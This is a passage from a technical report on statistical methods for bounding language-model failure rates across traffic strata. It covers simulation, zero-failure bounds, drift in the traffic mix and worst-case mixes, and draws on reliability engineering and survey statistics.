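If the rates are correlated, the variance gains the term $2\sum_{j<k} E[w_j w_k]\operatorname{Cov}(p_j, p_k)$. One likely cause is a shared grader, since one that misses a fifth of all failures makes the estimates for every stratum too low. With four equally uncertain contributions, perfect correlation would double the standard deviation of the total. The effect is smaller when one stratum accounts for most of the uncertainty. In the invented deployment, suppose B's rate had a standard deviation as large as its mean. Perfect correlation with the error in D's rate would then raise the standard deviation of their combined contribution by at most about a fifth.

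### Simulating the total

The variance does not give a reliable interval by itself, because the distribution of the total is lopsided. Simulation avoids this problem.

1. Count the requests from each stratum in the traffic sample and add a small prior count to each. Draw a set of weights from the Dirichlet distribution with these numbers as parameters. (The Dirichlet is a standard distribution for shares that sum to 1. To draw from it, draw one gamma variable per stratum, with the stratum's parameter as its shape, and divide each by their sum.)
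2. For each stratum, draw a failure rate from a Beta distribution whose parameters are the number of failures and the number of passes, each plus a small prior count. If the rate comes from a fitted tail, resample the test scores with replacement, refit the tail and calculate the rate from the new fit.
3. Multiply each weight by its rate and add the products.
4. Repeat this 100,000 times, sort the totals, and report the median and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

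For a one-in-$n$ level, the developer replaces step 3 by solving $\sum_k w_k S_k(t) = 1/n$ with the weights and tails of that draw.

Resampling the scores captures the sampling error of the tail fit, but not the error from assuming the wrong tail shape. The Gumbel-tail forecasts of Jones and colleagues were off by more than a factor of ten on average in their main test, so an interval from resampling alone could be much too narrow.

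The prior counts matter most where there are few failures. Adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary pass to each stratum is a common way to express ignorance about a rate. For A, the everyday stratum, 1,000 prompts with no failures would then give a mean failure rate of about 0.001. Multiplied by A's weight of 0.9, this is about 8,000 times $\theta$, and it comes entirely from the prior. A stratum without failures needs an upper bound instead of a simulated rate like this, so the example below follows only D.

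### Ten sightings and ten failures

Suppose that D appears 10 times in a million sampled requests, and that 10 of 1,000 test prompts from D fail. D's estimated contribution is $10^{-5} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-7}$. The weight and the rate each have a relative variance of about 0.1, and their product adds 0.01. The relative standard deviation is the square root of 0.21, or about 0.46. (Leaving out the product gives 0.45.)

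The table compares this with the results of collecting more data. The intervals run from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile, and the prior counts are negligible.

| Requests sorted | Test prompts from D | Relative standard deviation | 95% interval for D's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.46 | $3.5 \times 10^{-8}$ to $2.1 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 0.32 | $4.8 \times 10^{-8}$ to $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$ |
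| 100 million | 1,000 | 0.32 | $4.8 \times 10^{-8}$ to $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 0.14 | $7.5 \times 10^{-8}$ to $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ |

A hundredfold increase in test prompts reduces the relative standard deviation by less than a third, because the weight is still estimated from only ten sightings in the traffic sample. Collecting ten times as many test prompts and ten times as much traffic would reduce it far more.

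The distribution is skewed to the right because a product of two positive numbers cannot fall below zero but can rise a long way when both factors are high. The median is about $9.2 \times 10^{-8}$, slightly below the mean. Taking the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations would give an interval from $1.0 \times 10^{-8}$ to $1.9 \times 10^{-7}$. The simulated contribution would almost never fall below that interval but would exceed it about 4.5% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%. The symmetric interval therefore understates the chance of a high failure rate, which is what the developer is worried about.

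With fewer sightings, the symmetric interval can include negative values, which are impossible for a contribution. If D had appeared only once in the traffic sample, the interval would run from −1.1 to 3.1 times the estimated contribution.

The example also assumes that errors in the weight and the rate are unrelated. This is reasonable for sampling errors, since the traffic sample and the test prompts are separate data, but much less reasonable for real changes after release, because a widely shared attack raises both the weight and the rate. If the two errors were perfectly correlated, D's expected contribution would be 10% higher and its relative standard deviation would be about 0.65.

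### Population shares that come from another survey

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they poststratify to population counts, called control totals, that are themselves estimates. A control total from a complete census has no sampling error, but the error in one from another survey passes into the final estimate, just as an error in $w_k$ passes into $\theta$.

Dever and Valliant (2010) found in *A comparison of variance estimators for poststratification to estimated control totals* that traditional variance estimators, which ignore this error, can seriously underestimate the variance, and that two estimators designed for estimated totals can reduce the bias. They observe in *General Regression Estimation Adjusted for Undercoverage and Estimated Control Totals* (2016) that many researchers still use the standard formulas, in effect assuming that the extra variance is negligible.

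For D, the uncertainty in the weight is far from negligible. A developer who treated D's weight as known would report a relative standard deviation of 0.31 instead of 0.46, and a nominal 95% interval would contain the true contribution only about 82% of the time. Testing with 100,000 prompts would improve the estimate somewhat, lowering the correct relative standard deviation to 0.32, but the developer would report 0.03, and the interval would contain the true contribution only about 15% of the time. (Both coverage figures use a normal approximation.)

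A method from survey statistics closely resembles the simulation. Statisticians often estimate a variance by recalculating a result on many altered versions of the sample, known as replicates. *Replication variance estimation after sample-based calibration* creates new control totals for each replicate, so that the variation between replicates includes the uncertainty of the totals. Reusing the original totals in every replicate would be like running the simulation with one fixed set of weights. The paper applies this method to two 2016 surveys of fishing, hunting and wildlife recreation, one of which supplies control totals for the other.

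### Uncertain profiles in ordinary software

Software engineers have used both the variance formula and the full distribution. In *Software Reliability Estimation under Uncertainty* (2004), Goševa-Popstojanova and Kamavaram use the variance formula, which they call the method of moments. They model a program as a set of components that pass control to one another with given transition probabilities. They write the program's reliability as a function of these probabilities and each component's reliability, then approximate that function with a Taylor series around the mean. The variance of the result depends on the variances of the inputs and on the covariances between transition probabilities out of the same component, which are correlated because they must sum to 1.

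The method needs only means and variances, not whole distributions or random draws. However, its basic version leaves out the product of the two variances. Including that product would raise the variance by only about 2% in the paper's main example, but when a stratum has been seen once in traffic and has produced one failure in testing, omitting the product would remove a third of the variance. The method also does not produce percentiles, which a developer needs when the distribution is skewed.

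In their examples, usage was usually the smaller source of uncertainty. In a European Space Agency program of almost 10,000 lines, with real faults put back into it, uncertainty about usage accounted for 9% of the variance in one faulty version and 18% in the other. In a separate ten-component example, it accounted for 4%. In a hypothetical program with a loop, the share rose from 15% to 45% when control returned to an earlier component more often.

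We can infer little from these percentages about a stratum such as D. They depend on the variances the researchers entered, and the components' reliabilities were mostly between 0.8 and 1. A language model's failure rates may differ by a factor of millions between strata, which makes the matrix term of the variance formula much more important.

Pietrantuono and colleagues take the second approach, using a Dirichlet distribution for the operational profile and a Beta distribution for each failure rate. They credit Adams (1996) with suggesting the Dirichlet. From the resulting distribution of the overall failure rate $\theta$, they calculate its expected value, the probability that it exceeds a chosen limit, and the chance of surviving the next $n$ requests without a failure. They calculate the chance of survival by averaging $(1-\theta)^n$ over the distribution instead of using a single estimate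 of $\theta$. With D's ten sightings and ten failures, averaging gives a 60% chance of at least one failure from D in 10 million requests, compared with 63% from the point estimate.

One of their worked examples has five strata, 4,000 observed requests and five failures. The expected failure rate is 0.0025, twice the observed rate of 0.00125, because the ignorance prior adds about one imaginary failure to each stratum. Dividing the same data into more strata would raise the estimate further.

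Applying the variance formula to the numbers in that example shows that uncertainty in the profile contributes only about 0.2% of the variance. The contribution is small because even the rarest stratum appears 300 times and the mean failure rates differ by a factor of less than eight. In the example with ten sightings of D, by contrast, uncertainty in the weight accounts for about half of the variance in D's contribution.

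### HIP-LLM

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to language models. Its method, HIP-LLM, divides tasks into domains such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. An operational profile gives every domain a weight and every subdomain a weight within its domain. The product of these two weights is the equivalent of $w_k$. The overall success rate is the weighted sum of the subdomains' success rates, and raising it to the power $n$ gives the chance of completing $n$ independent tasks without a failure.

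In HIP-LLM, subdomains in the same domain share a Beta prior whose mean and strength are also uncertain, so results from one subdomain influence the estimates for the others. This allows for correlated rates, which Pietrantuono and colleagues left for future work. HIP-LLM treats separate domains as independent.

HIP-LLM also avoids choosing a single prior. The analyst gives a range for each of the prior's parameters, and the method calculates a distribution for many combinations within these ranges. The highest and lowest results form an envelope. A coin that lands heads three times in ten tosses is a simple illustration. If the two parameters of the Beta prior can each be anything from 1 to 3, the estimated probability of heads ranges from 0.29 to 0.43. (The paper prints a narrower range of 0.31 to 0.38, apparently by mistake.)

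Sharing information between subdomains could be harmful when failures are very rare. Suppose the four invented strata shared a prior worth 25 test prompts, with a mean failure rate of 0.25%, their average in the test. This would add only 0.06 imaginary failures to A's 1,000 clean results, but it would make A's estimated contribution nearly 500 times $\theta$. The model would probably learn to share less between strata that differ so much, but even a hundredth of this effect would be nearly five times $\theta$.

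The experiments used four public benchmarks, two for coding and two for reasoning, and four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no real usage data, so they set the weights in proportion to the size of each benchmark, which gave coding 14.9% of the total and reasoning 85.1%. They say such weights are unsuitable for real deployments.

To test the effect of the profile, they varied the weight of RACE-H, a reading-comprehension benchmark, within the reasoning domain, using 10%, 51.7% and 90%. GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly on the other reasoning benchmark but only 55% on RACE-H. On these figures, raising RACE-H's weight from 10% to 90% increases its failure rate in the domain from about 13% to 41%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% on the other benchmark and 84% on RACE-H, so the same change increases its failure rate only from about 11% to 15%.

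The paper says that the weights can be constants or probability distributions, but its theorems for future reliability assume constants, and none of the reported experiments uses distributions. The RACE-H experiment compares three fixed profiles. Another perturbs the true profile by up to 20% but then treats the perturbed version as known.

That second experiment shows that HIP-LLM's intervals don't allow for uncertainty about the profile. It simulates a system with a true success rate of 0.586 and compares estimates under the true profile, the perturbed one, and one proportional to the size of each dataset. In the smaller of two simulations, with 100 to 1,000 samples per subdomain, the 90% interval was 0.065 wide under the true profile and 0.063 wide under the perturbed one, though uncertainty about the profile should have made the second interval wider. The interval was narrowest, at 0.041,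 under the dataset-based profile, which ignored real usage.

The larger simulation is hard to interpret. The three competing methods had larger errors with the true profile than with either wrong one, which suggests that chance in the simulated data mattered more than the profile. Two of HIP-LLM's three ranges for the median also lie outside its own 90% intervals. This is impossible under the paper's definitions, so some of the printed numbers must be wrong.

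Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe their treatment of profile uncertainty as simplified and leave better models to future work. HIP-LLM could use weights from the Dirichlet simulation without much difficulty, but its published results do not show how well that would work. Those results also cover failure rates of tens of percent, where rare strata and long extrapolations are not an issue.

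### When future traffic differs from the sample

The most serious objection to the Dirichlet is that it describes the traffic the developer sampled, not the traffic that will arrive after release. If about 10,000 of a billion logged requests came from D, the relative standard deviation of D's weight would be only 1%. Yet OpenAI's replay experiments suggest that the weights behind some common misbehaviors may have changed by as much as a factor of 2.5 in a couple of months. Sorting more old traffic would reduce the 1% but wouldn't account for such changes.

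Discounting the old data, for example by dividing all the counts by 100 before drawing the weights, makes every weight more uncertain, but a single Dirichlet cannot give each weight a realistic amount of variation. For A's share to have a realistic standard deviation of five percentage points around 90%, the parameters would have to sum to about 35. The parameter for D, the dangerous stratum, would then be 0.00035, and D would receive less than one request in a billion in more than 99% of draws.

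A better approach is to allow separately for change in D's weight. The developer draws the past weight as before, multiplies it by a random drift factor, and rescales the other weights so that all the weights sum to 1. Suppose the drift factor is lognormal, with a median of 1 and a 95% chance of falling between 0.4 and 2.5. The interval for D's contribution then widens from $[3.5 \times 10^{-8}, 2.1 \times 10^{-7}]$ to $[2.4 \times 10^{-8}, 3.2 \times 10^{-7}]$. Even with perfect data about past traffic and D's failure rate, drift would still leave an interval of $[4 \times 10^{-8}, 2.5 \times 10^{-7}]$.

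After release, the developer can also let new traffic replace the old. Pietrantuono and colleagues describe discarding old observations and starting again, or mixing a distribution based on the full history with one based on recent requests. They prefer to run several Dirichlet models with histories of different lengths and choose the one that best predicts the latest split between strata. They compare the models by the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that two models assign to the new data.

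They tested this on five text-processing web services. They first tested each service with equal weights, then sent it 2,500 requests under one profile and 2,500 under another. When the profile changed by about 30%, the average error in the failure probability was 0.029 if they used the whole history and 0.005 if they used the Bayes factor to choose how much history to include. For a change of about 70%, the errors were 0.054 and 0.019. Choosing the history length this way also beat a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking changing quantities, in all ten comparisons.

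The services failed on between about 2% and 29% of requests under the final profiles, and each had only four to six strata. At one request in 100,000, D would be unlikely to appear in 2,500 requests. The choice of history length would also depend mostly on the common strata. If D's weight rose tenfold, giving about ten requests in a new sample of 100,000 instead of one, this would add about 14 to the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favor of the new profile. A shift of one percentage point from B to A would add about 57. A developer should therefore check D's count separately, because ordinary traffic could look stable, or change for unrelated reasons, while D grew.

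None of these updates helps before release, when the developer has to judge how likely changes are that haven't happened yet. The lognormal drift factor gives almost no probability to a sudden attack that raises both D's weight and its failure rate, but a developer can add such an attack explicitly. In the earlier example of a posted prompt that worked nine times out of ten, $\theta$ became 32 times as large. Giving that event a 5% probability would raise the expected total about 2.6-fold while barely changing the median. Past traffic provides little basis for choosing 5% over 1% or 20%, and a developer who can't defend a probability would do better to bound the total over a set of plausible mixes.

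## Upper bounds when testing found no failures

The simulated interval for the invented deployment covered only stratum D, because none of the 1,000 prompts in A, B or C failed. The estimated failure rate in each of those strata is zero, so each adds nothing to the estimate of $\theta$, whatever its weight. But a model that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests, so passing every test is compatible with many failure rates above zero. Medical statisticians have long known this. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

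The calculation that bounded the weight of a stratum missing from the traffic sample also bounds a failure rate. After $m$ clean tests on independent random requests from a stratum, the upper bound on its failure rate $p$ at confidence $1-\alpha$ is

$$p = 1-\alpha^{1/m} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{m}.$$

For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and the bound is about $3/m$, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 0.3%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates a bound of 0.57% when there are no failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

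Kaur also calculates how strongly a run with no failures favors a lower failure rate over a higher one. Such a run on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is substantial evidence for the lower rate, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

### Why adding separate bounds is too pessimistic

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests in five strata, in proportion to their traffic, and all of them pass. Ignoring the strata gives an upper bound on $\theta$ of about 0.001. If the developer instead calculates a bound for each stratum, multiplies it by the stratum's weight $w_k$ and adds the results, the total can be nearly five times as high. A stratum with $m_k$ tests adds about $3w_k/m_k$ to the total. Under proportional testing this equals $3/3{,}000$ for every stratum, which is about the same as the bound that ignores strata. Sorting the same tests into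 50 strata could make the total almost 50 times as high as that bound.

The sum is a valid upper bound, but it is looser than necessary because it sets the failure rates of all five strata to their 95% bounds at once. A stratum with a failure rate that high has a 5% chance of passing all its tests, so the chance that all five strata would pass is $0.05^5$, or about three in ten million. A 95% bound on the total only has to allow for combinations of failure rates that would produce no failures in testing at least 5% of the time.

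### Deriving the joint bound

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) derives that bound for nuclear protection systems, which shut down a reactor when something goes wrong. Engineers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies on the computer-based system at the Sizewell B power station in England to support a claim that it fails at most once in 1,000 emergencies. The different kinds of emergency correspond to strata, and their frequencies in a real plant may differ from those in the tests. In this report's notation, the derivation has four steps.

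1. Write down the probability that every test passes, $\prod_k (1-p_k)^{m_k}$. Keep every combination of failure rates for which this is at least $\alpha$. The upper bound is the highest value of $\sum_k w_k p_k$ among those combinations.
2. Replace each $1-p_k$ by $e^{-p_k}$, which is never smaller. Taking logarithms turns the condition into $\sum_k m_k p_k \le \ln(1/\alpha)$. This admits some extra combinations and excludes none, so it can only raise the bound.
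3. Treat $\ln(1/\alpha)$ as a budget. Raising $p_k$ by a small amount $\delta$ costs $m_k\delta$ and adds $w_k\delta$ to the total, so each unit of budget buys $w_k/m_k$. The highest total comes from spending on the stratum with the largest ratio until its failure rate reaches 1, then moving to the next largest. Bishop and Povyakalo compare this to filling a row of bins in order.
4. If the budget runs out before the first bin is full, the whole of it goes to one stratum, and

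$$\theta \;\le\; \max_k \left(\frac{w_k}{m_k}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The bound has the stated confidence because, if the true rates were outside the set in step 1, the probability of finding no failures would have been below $\alpha$.

The stratum with the fewest tests relative to its traffic sets the bound, and it may not be the most dangerous one. Suppose better safeguards fix stratum D, and all 4,000 prompts in the invented test, 1,000 from each stratum, now pass. The bound is $0.9/1{,}000 \times 3 = 0.0027$, and it comes from the everyday requests in A. D's ratio of traffic to tests is 90,000 times smaller than A's, so even a large error in D's weight would not affect the bound. But the bound is too high to be much use for a catastrophic failure.

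### When the single-stratum formula is loose

If the first bin fills up, the formula in step 4 is still valid but gives a higher bound than necessary, because it assigns that stratum a failure rate above 1. This can happen only if the stratum has fewer than $\ln(1/\alpha)$ tests, so three tests are enough to avoid it at 95% confidence, and five at 99%.

For a stratum with no tests, the formula gives infinity, but bin-filling gives a finite bound. The stratum's failure rate can be set to 1 without using any of the budget, so the stratum adds its entire weight to the bound. If untested kinds of request made up 0.2% of traffic, the bound would be at least 0.002, however much the other kinds were tested.

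The exponential approximation in step 2 is also inaccurate when the worst stratum has few tests. Its relative error is at most

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)/m_k}{1-\alpha^{1/m_k}} - 1,$$

or 27% with six tests and 0.6% with 234. (The formula printed in the paper omits the division by $m_k$, but the 27% that the paper reports includes it.) A computer can solve the problem in step 1 exactly, but the simple formula makes it easier to see what happens when the mix changes.

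### The scale factor for a changed mix

If the developer runs $m$ tests in exact proportion to the traffic, every ratio $w_k/m_k$ equals $1/m$, and the joint bound is the ordinary $\ln(1/\alpha)/m$. For any other mix, the bound is larger by the factor

$$S = \max_k \frac{w_k}{m_k/m},$$

the largest ratio of a stratum's share of deployment to its share of the tests. This factor is the same at every confidence level. It is never below 1, since both sets of shares sum to 1. The clean run is worth only $m/S$ tests drawn in proportion to the actual traffic.

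Errors in the mix matter most for rare strata. A class of request might have an estimated share of $10^{-6}$ and receive that share of the tests. If its true share could be higher by $10^{-4}$, then $S$ could be as large as 101. Bishop and Povyakalo use this case to warn that the bound could rise by two orders of magnitude in operation. The bound rises by the full amount only if the class has had several tests, which takes several million tests in total. With a million tests, only one of them from this class, the exact bound would rise about 32-fold, from $3.0 \times 10^{-6}$ to $9.6 \times 10^{-5}$.

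Their numerical example uses 3,000 clean tests in five classes, with 234, 540, 6, 720 and 1,500 tests, and allows for errors of up to 0.1 in a class's share. In the worst case, the class with six tests has a share of 0.102 instead of 0.002, and the largest class's share falls by the same amount.

| Tests | Deployment mix | Single-stratum formula | Exact 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 3,000 | Same as the tests | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
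| Original 3,000 | Smallest class larger by 0.1 | 0.051 | 0.040 |
| 300 more in the smallest class | Worst error of 0.1 in any class | 0.0023 | 0.0023 |
| 300 more in every class | Worst error of 0.1 in any class | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

The original error multiplies the exact bound by 40. With 300 extra tests in the smallest class, an error there no longer raises the bound at all. The 0.0023 in the third row comes from the same error in the class with 234 tests, which is now the most exposed. (The paper's table prints 0.0022, but its formula gives 0.0023, which also fits its statement that the bound rises by a factor of 2.3.)

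Bishop and Povyakalo also criticize an earlier formula by Ehrenberger, $\ln(1/\alpha)\sum_k w_k^2/m_k$, which sums squared weights much as a variance formula does. For the changed mix it gives about 0.006, far below the exact 0.040. They report 0.0021, apparently because they left out the factor of $\ln 20$, but either figure would give a developer false confidence.

### Padding the tests

The developer adds $m\,\Delta w$ tests to a stratum to guard against an error of up to $\Delta w$ in its weight. The extra tests keep the bound from rising if the stratum is more common than expected, but they do not lower the bound for the expected mix.

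This takes very few tests for rare strata. In the invented deployment, bounding $\theta$ at $10^{-6}$ with 95% confidence takes about 3 million clean tests, allocated in proportion to the traffic. Only 30 of these would come from D, so if D's weight were ten times the estimate, the bound would rise almost tenfold. Another 270 clean tests from D, less than 0.01% of the total, would prevent that. With 1,000 tests from D, its weight could be 33 times the estimate before the bound began to rise.

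If the errors are hard to estimate, a developer can set a minimum number of tests for every stratum. Bishop and Povyakalo calculate that a minimum of five would add at most 250 tests for 50 very rare classes, compared with the 4,600 needed for 99% confidence in a failure rate of 0.001. However, five tests out of 4,600 are enough only if the stratum's share is at most about 0.1%. A developer who knows only that no stratum's share exceeds $w_{\max}$ needs $w_{\max}\ln(1/\alpha)/\tau$ tests in every stratum to keep the total below a tolerance $\tau$. If $w_{\max}$ is 0.9 and $\tau$ is $10^{-6}$, each stratum needs 2.7 million tests.

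Running the 3 million tests is the main expense. It is feasible for short text responses that a program can grade, but much less so for agents that work for an hour on each task. Most of the tests would cover everyday requests that the developer already believes are safe, because the bound doesn't take that belief into account.

A Bayesian assessment can give credit for testing that found no failures, but the answer then depends on the prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, limit this dependence. The assessor states only the probability that the failure rate lies in each of several ranges, and the method finds the prior that fits those probabilities and gives the most pessimistic prediction. The method covers a single failure rate, so a developer would have to extend it to handle several strata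 with uncertain weights.

### Bishop's earlier rescaling method

Bishop's 2002 method, which multiplied the bound for a reactor program by as much as 346, averages the ratios of operational use to test use instead of taking the largest. With $N$ faults and $T$ test runs, the original bound is $N/(eT)$. For a new profile, Bishop multiplies it by

$$\sum_j \frac{L_j}{L}\,\frac{q'_j}{q_j},$$

where $L_j/L$ is segment $j$'s share of the program's code, and $q_j$ and $q'_j$ are the numbers of times it executes per run in testing and in operation.

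The average is appropriate only because Bishop assumes that a fault is equally likely to be in any line of code. Bishop acknowledges that the averaged factor would be too low if all the faults were in the segment with the largest ratio. The joint bound makes no assumption about where the failures are, so it has to allow for all of them being in the worst place.

Under Bishop's assumption, some test profiles are "fair", meaning that the bound is the same for every operational profile. With two branches, a fair test profile runs each in proportion to the amount of code it contains. If operational use then shifts toward one branch, that branch's contribution to the bound rises by as much as the other's falls. Loops, shared subroutines and linked decisions usually make perfect fairness impossible, but testers can come close. For the reactor program, Bishop calculated that a change of profile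 could multiply the bound by up to 1,059 if test inputs were clustered around central values, 6.6 if they were evenly spread, and 5.0 if they were tilted slightly toward the extremes.

This method transfers poorly to language models because a developer cannot count a model's faults and has no equivalent of lines of code for estimating how likely each stratum is to contain one. A rare stratum may cause most of the failures, so weighting the ratios by traffic would not help, and using the largest ratio is safer.

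### Bounds after a few failures

The joint bound applies only if every test passes. Epidemiologists have a method that also works after some failures, because they face the same problem when they compare disease rates between populations with different age distributions. They calculate the rate in each age group, then average the rates, weighting each by that group's share of a standard population. *Confidence Intervals for Directly Standardized Rates* (Fay and Feuer, 1997) gives an interval for this average when the counts are small.

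Let $x_k$ be the number of failures in stratum $k$, and let $u_k = w_k/m_k$, the amount that one failure there adds to the estimated total. The usual poststratified estimate is $y = \sum_k u_k x_k$, and its estimated variance is $v = \sum_k u_k^2 x_k$. For the upper limit, Fay and Feuer add one imaginary failure in the stratum where it would increase the estimate most. The limit is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of a gamma distribution with mean $y + u_{\max}$ and variance $v + u_{\max}^2$, where $u_{\max}$ is the largest $u_k$.

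With no failures, $y$ and $v$ are both zero. The gamma distribution then has mean $u_{\max}$ and variance $u_{\max}^2$, which makes it an exponential distribution. The probability that it exceeds $t$ is $e^{-t/u_{\max}}$, so the limit is

$$u_{\max}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} = \max_k\left(\frac{w_k}{m_k}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

This is the same expression that Bishop and Povyakalo derived twenty years later by a different route. (Fay and Feuer use two-sided intervals, which put $\alpha/2$ in place of $\alpha$ and raise the 95% limit by 23%.)

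When some tests fail, the gamma limit depends heavily on where the failures occur. Suppose the invented deployment has 3 million proportional tests, but with D raised to 1,000 tests. If every test passes, the one-sided 95% limit is $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$. Ten failures in D raise it only to $1.09 \times 10^{-6}$, but a single failure in A raises it to $1.58 \times 10^{-6}$, because one failure in A adds as much to the estimate as 33 in D.

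Padding protects much less against errors in a rare stratum's weight once that stratum has produced failures. If all 1,000 tests in D pass, a tenfold error in D's weight leaves the limit unchanged. After ten failures, the same error roughly doubles the limit, from $1.09 \times 10^{-6}$ to $2.17 \times 10^{-6}$.

Fay and Feuer show the danger of having little data on a heavily weighted group, using records of Down syndrome births in Michigan from 1950 to 1964. Among fifth or later children, there were 740 cases, but none among the 327 born to mothers under 20. Few mothers that young have five children, so standardizing to all births gave this small group a very large weight. One more case in the group would have raised the overall rate from 75.5 to 110.2 per 100,000. The gamma method gives an upper limit of 188.3, while two other methods give about 84. In simulations based on these data, the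 other methods' upper limits fell below the true rate 16% and 20% of the time, against a target of 2.5%. The gamma limit was never below the true rate, but it was often much higher than necessary.

Nobody has proved that the gamma interval always achieves its stated confidence. *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals* (Talih, Anderson and Parker, 2022) reports that it has done so in every simulation to date. Three modified versions usually give narrower intervals, but their coverage sometimes fell below 95% on sparse county death records. The gamma interval treats the weights as known, so a developer still has to recalculate it for other plausible traffic mixes.

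### What carries over to language models

The algebra applies to any system whose requests fall into strata, but the safety standard IEC 61508 lists conditions for such bounds that are harder for language models to meet than for reactor software. One condition is that test runs are independent. A reactor protection system restarts from the same state after each shutdown, and a developer can likewise begin each test in a new conversation. But the tests are still not independent if hundreds of prompts are variations on a few templates, because a model that passes one variation will probably pass the others from the same template.

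Kaur calculates that tests in clusters of 25 related prompts, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, carry about 29% as much information as the same number of independent tests. D's 1,000 tests would then count as roughly 290, and its weight could be about ten times the estimate, instead of 33 times, before the bound rose. Kaur cautions that an effective count is only an approximation and recommends modeling the correlation directly. Kaur also points out that an expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one test.

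Repeating the same inputs can inflate the count even more. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to read the official hazard statements for nine chemicals, ten times each. It made no errors in the 90 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 3.3%. Counting each chemical as a single test raises the bound to 28%. The researchers say their main analysis, which treats the runs as independent, probably gives ranges that are too narrow. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives bounds for clean runs that allow for doubts about independence. Salako and Muhammad note that in this line of work even small departures from independence can have a significant effect.

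The standard also requires a reliable way to detect failures. It is easy to see whether a simulated reactor emergency caused a shutdown, but judging a language model's answer may take an expert. If the grader catches a share $s_k$ of the failures in stratum $k$, then $m_k$ tests with no detected failures count as only $s_k m_k$ tests. Suppose the grader catches one in 50 of D's failures because the harmful content is in code or an unusual language. D's 1,000 tests then count as 20, and D sets the bound, which rises by half to $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$. If D's weight then increases, the bound increases in proportion. False alarms at a rate of one in 10,000 would also produce 300 apparent failures in 3 million tests, and people would have to check them all.

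After a real failure, nuclear engineers correct the software and restart the tests from the beginning. An AI developer who retrains the model and reuses the same prompts may only teach it to pass those prompts. Fresh prompts avoid this, but a run with no failures is still weaker evidence when it follows failed attempts. If retraining had no effect, a model with a 5% chance of completing each run without a failure would more likely than not do so at least once in 14 attempts.

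The strata also have to stay the same. Zhao (2026) warns in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a change in the software, its configuration or its environment can invalidate a reliability claim, and developers change all of these frequently. The scale factor, like any reweighting, cannot correct for a change within a stratum. As Kaur notes, a clean run on one distribution of prompts gives no upper bound on the failure rate for another unless something links the two. After 1,000 clean tests had put D's failure rate below 0.3%, a posted attack like the one in the earlier example, which worked nine times out of ten, could raise it to nearly 90%.

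## Worst-case totals over a set of plausible mixes

Past traffic gives little basis for estimating the probability that dangerous requests will become much more common after release. A developer can instead decide which deployment mixes are plausible and find the highest total among them. Let $\mathcal{W}$ be this set of plausible mixes, $w_k$ the estimated weights, and $w'_k$ the weights of any other mix in the set. The worst-case total is

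$$\theta_{\max} = \max_{w' \in \mathcal{W}} \sum_{k=1}^{K} w'_k\, p_k ,$$

with the failure rates $p_k$ held fixed for now.

This is a problem in robust optimization, which plans for the least favorable values of uncertain quantities. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces robust optimization to Soyster (1973). It traces the version in which a probability distribution is uncertain to Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order. That version applies here because a deployment mix is a distribution over strata.

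If every mix is plausible, the worst one puts all traffic in stratum D, which has the highest failure rate, and the total is that rate, 0.01. A worst-case total is useful only if the developer can justify a smaller set of mixes.

### A range for each weight

The simplest set gives each weight a lower limit $l_k$ and an upper limit $u_k$. Since the total and all the limits are linear in the weights, finding the worst case is a linear program, which you can solve by hand.

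1. Check that the lower limits sum to at most 1 and the upper limits to at least 1. Otherwise no mix satisfies them.
2. Give every stratum its lower limit.
3. Use the spare traffic, $1-\sum_k l_k$, to raise the stratum with the highest failure rate to its upper limit.
4. Do the same for the stratum with the next-highest failure rate, and continue until no traffic is left.

No other mix in the set has a higher total, because in any mix that departs from this order, moving some traffic from a safer stratum to a more dangerous one would raise the total.

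The table applies these steps to the four-stratum deployment, with invented limits.

| Stratum | Range for the weight | Weight in the worst mix | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.000002 to 0.00005 | 0.00005 | $5.0 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| C | 0.0005 to 0.002 | 0.002 | $2.0 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| B | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.19795 | $2.0 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| A | 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.8 | $8.0 \times 10^{-10}$ |

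The worst-case total is $5.2 \times 10^{-7}$, compared with $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ for the estimated mix. About 96% of it comes from D's upper limit, so the other ranges barely affect it. Starting with the safest stratum instead gives the lowest possible total, $2.6 \times 10^{-8}$.

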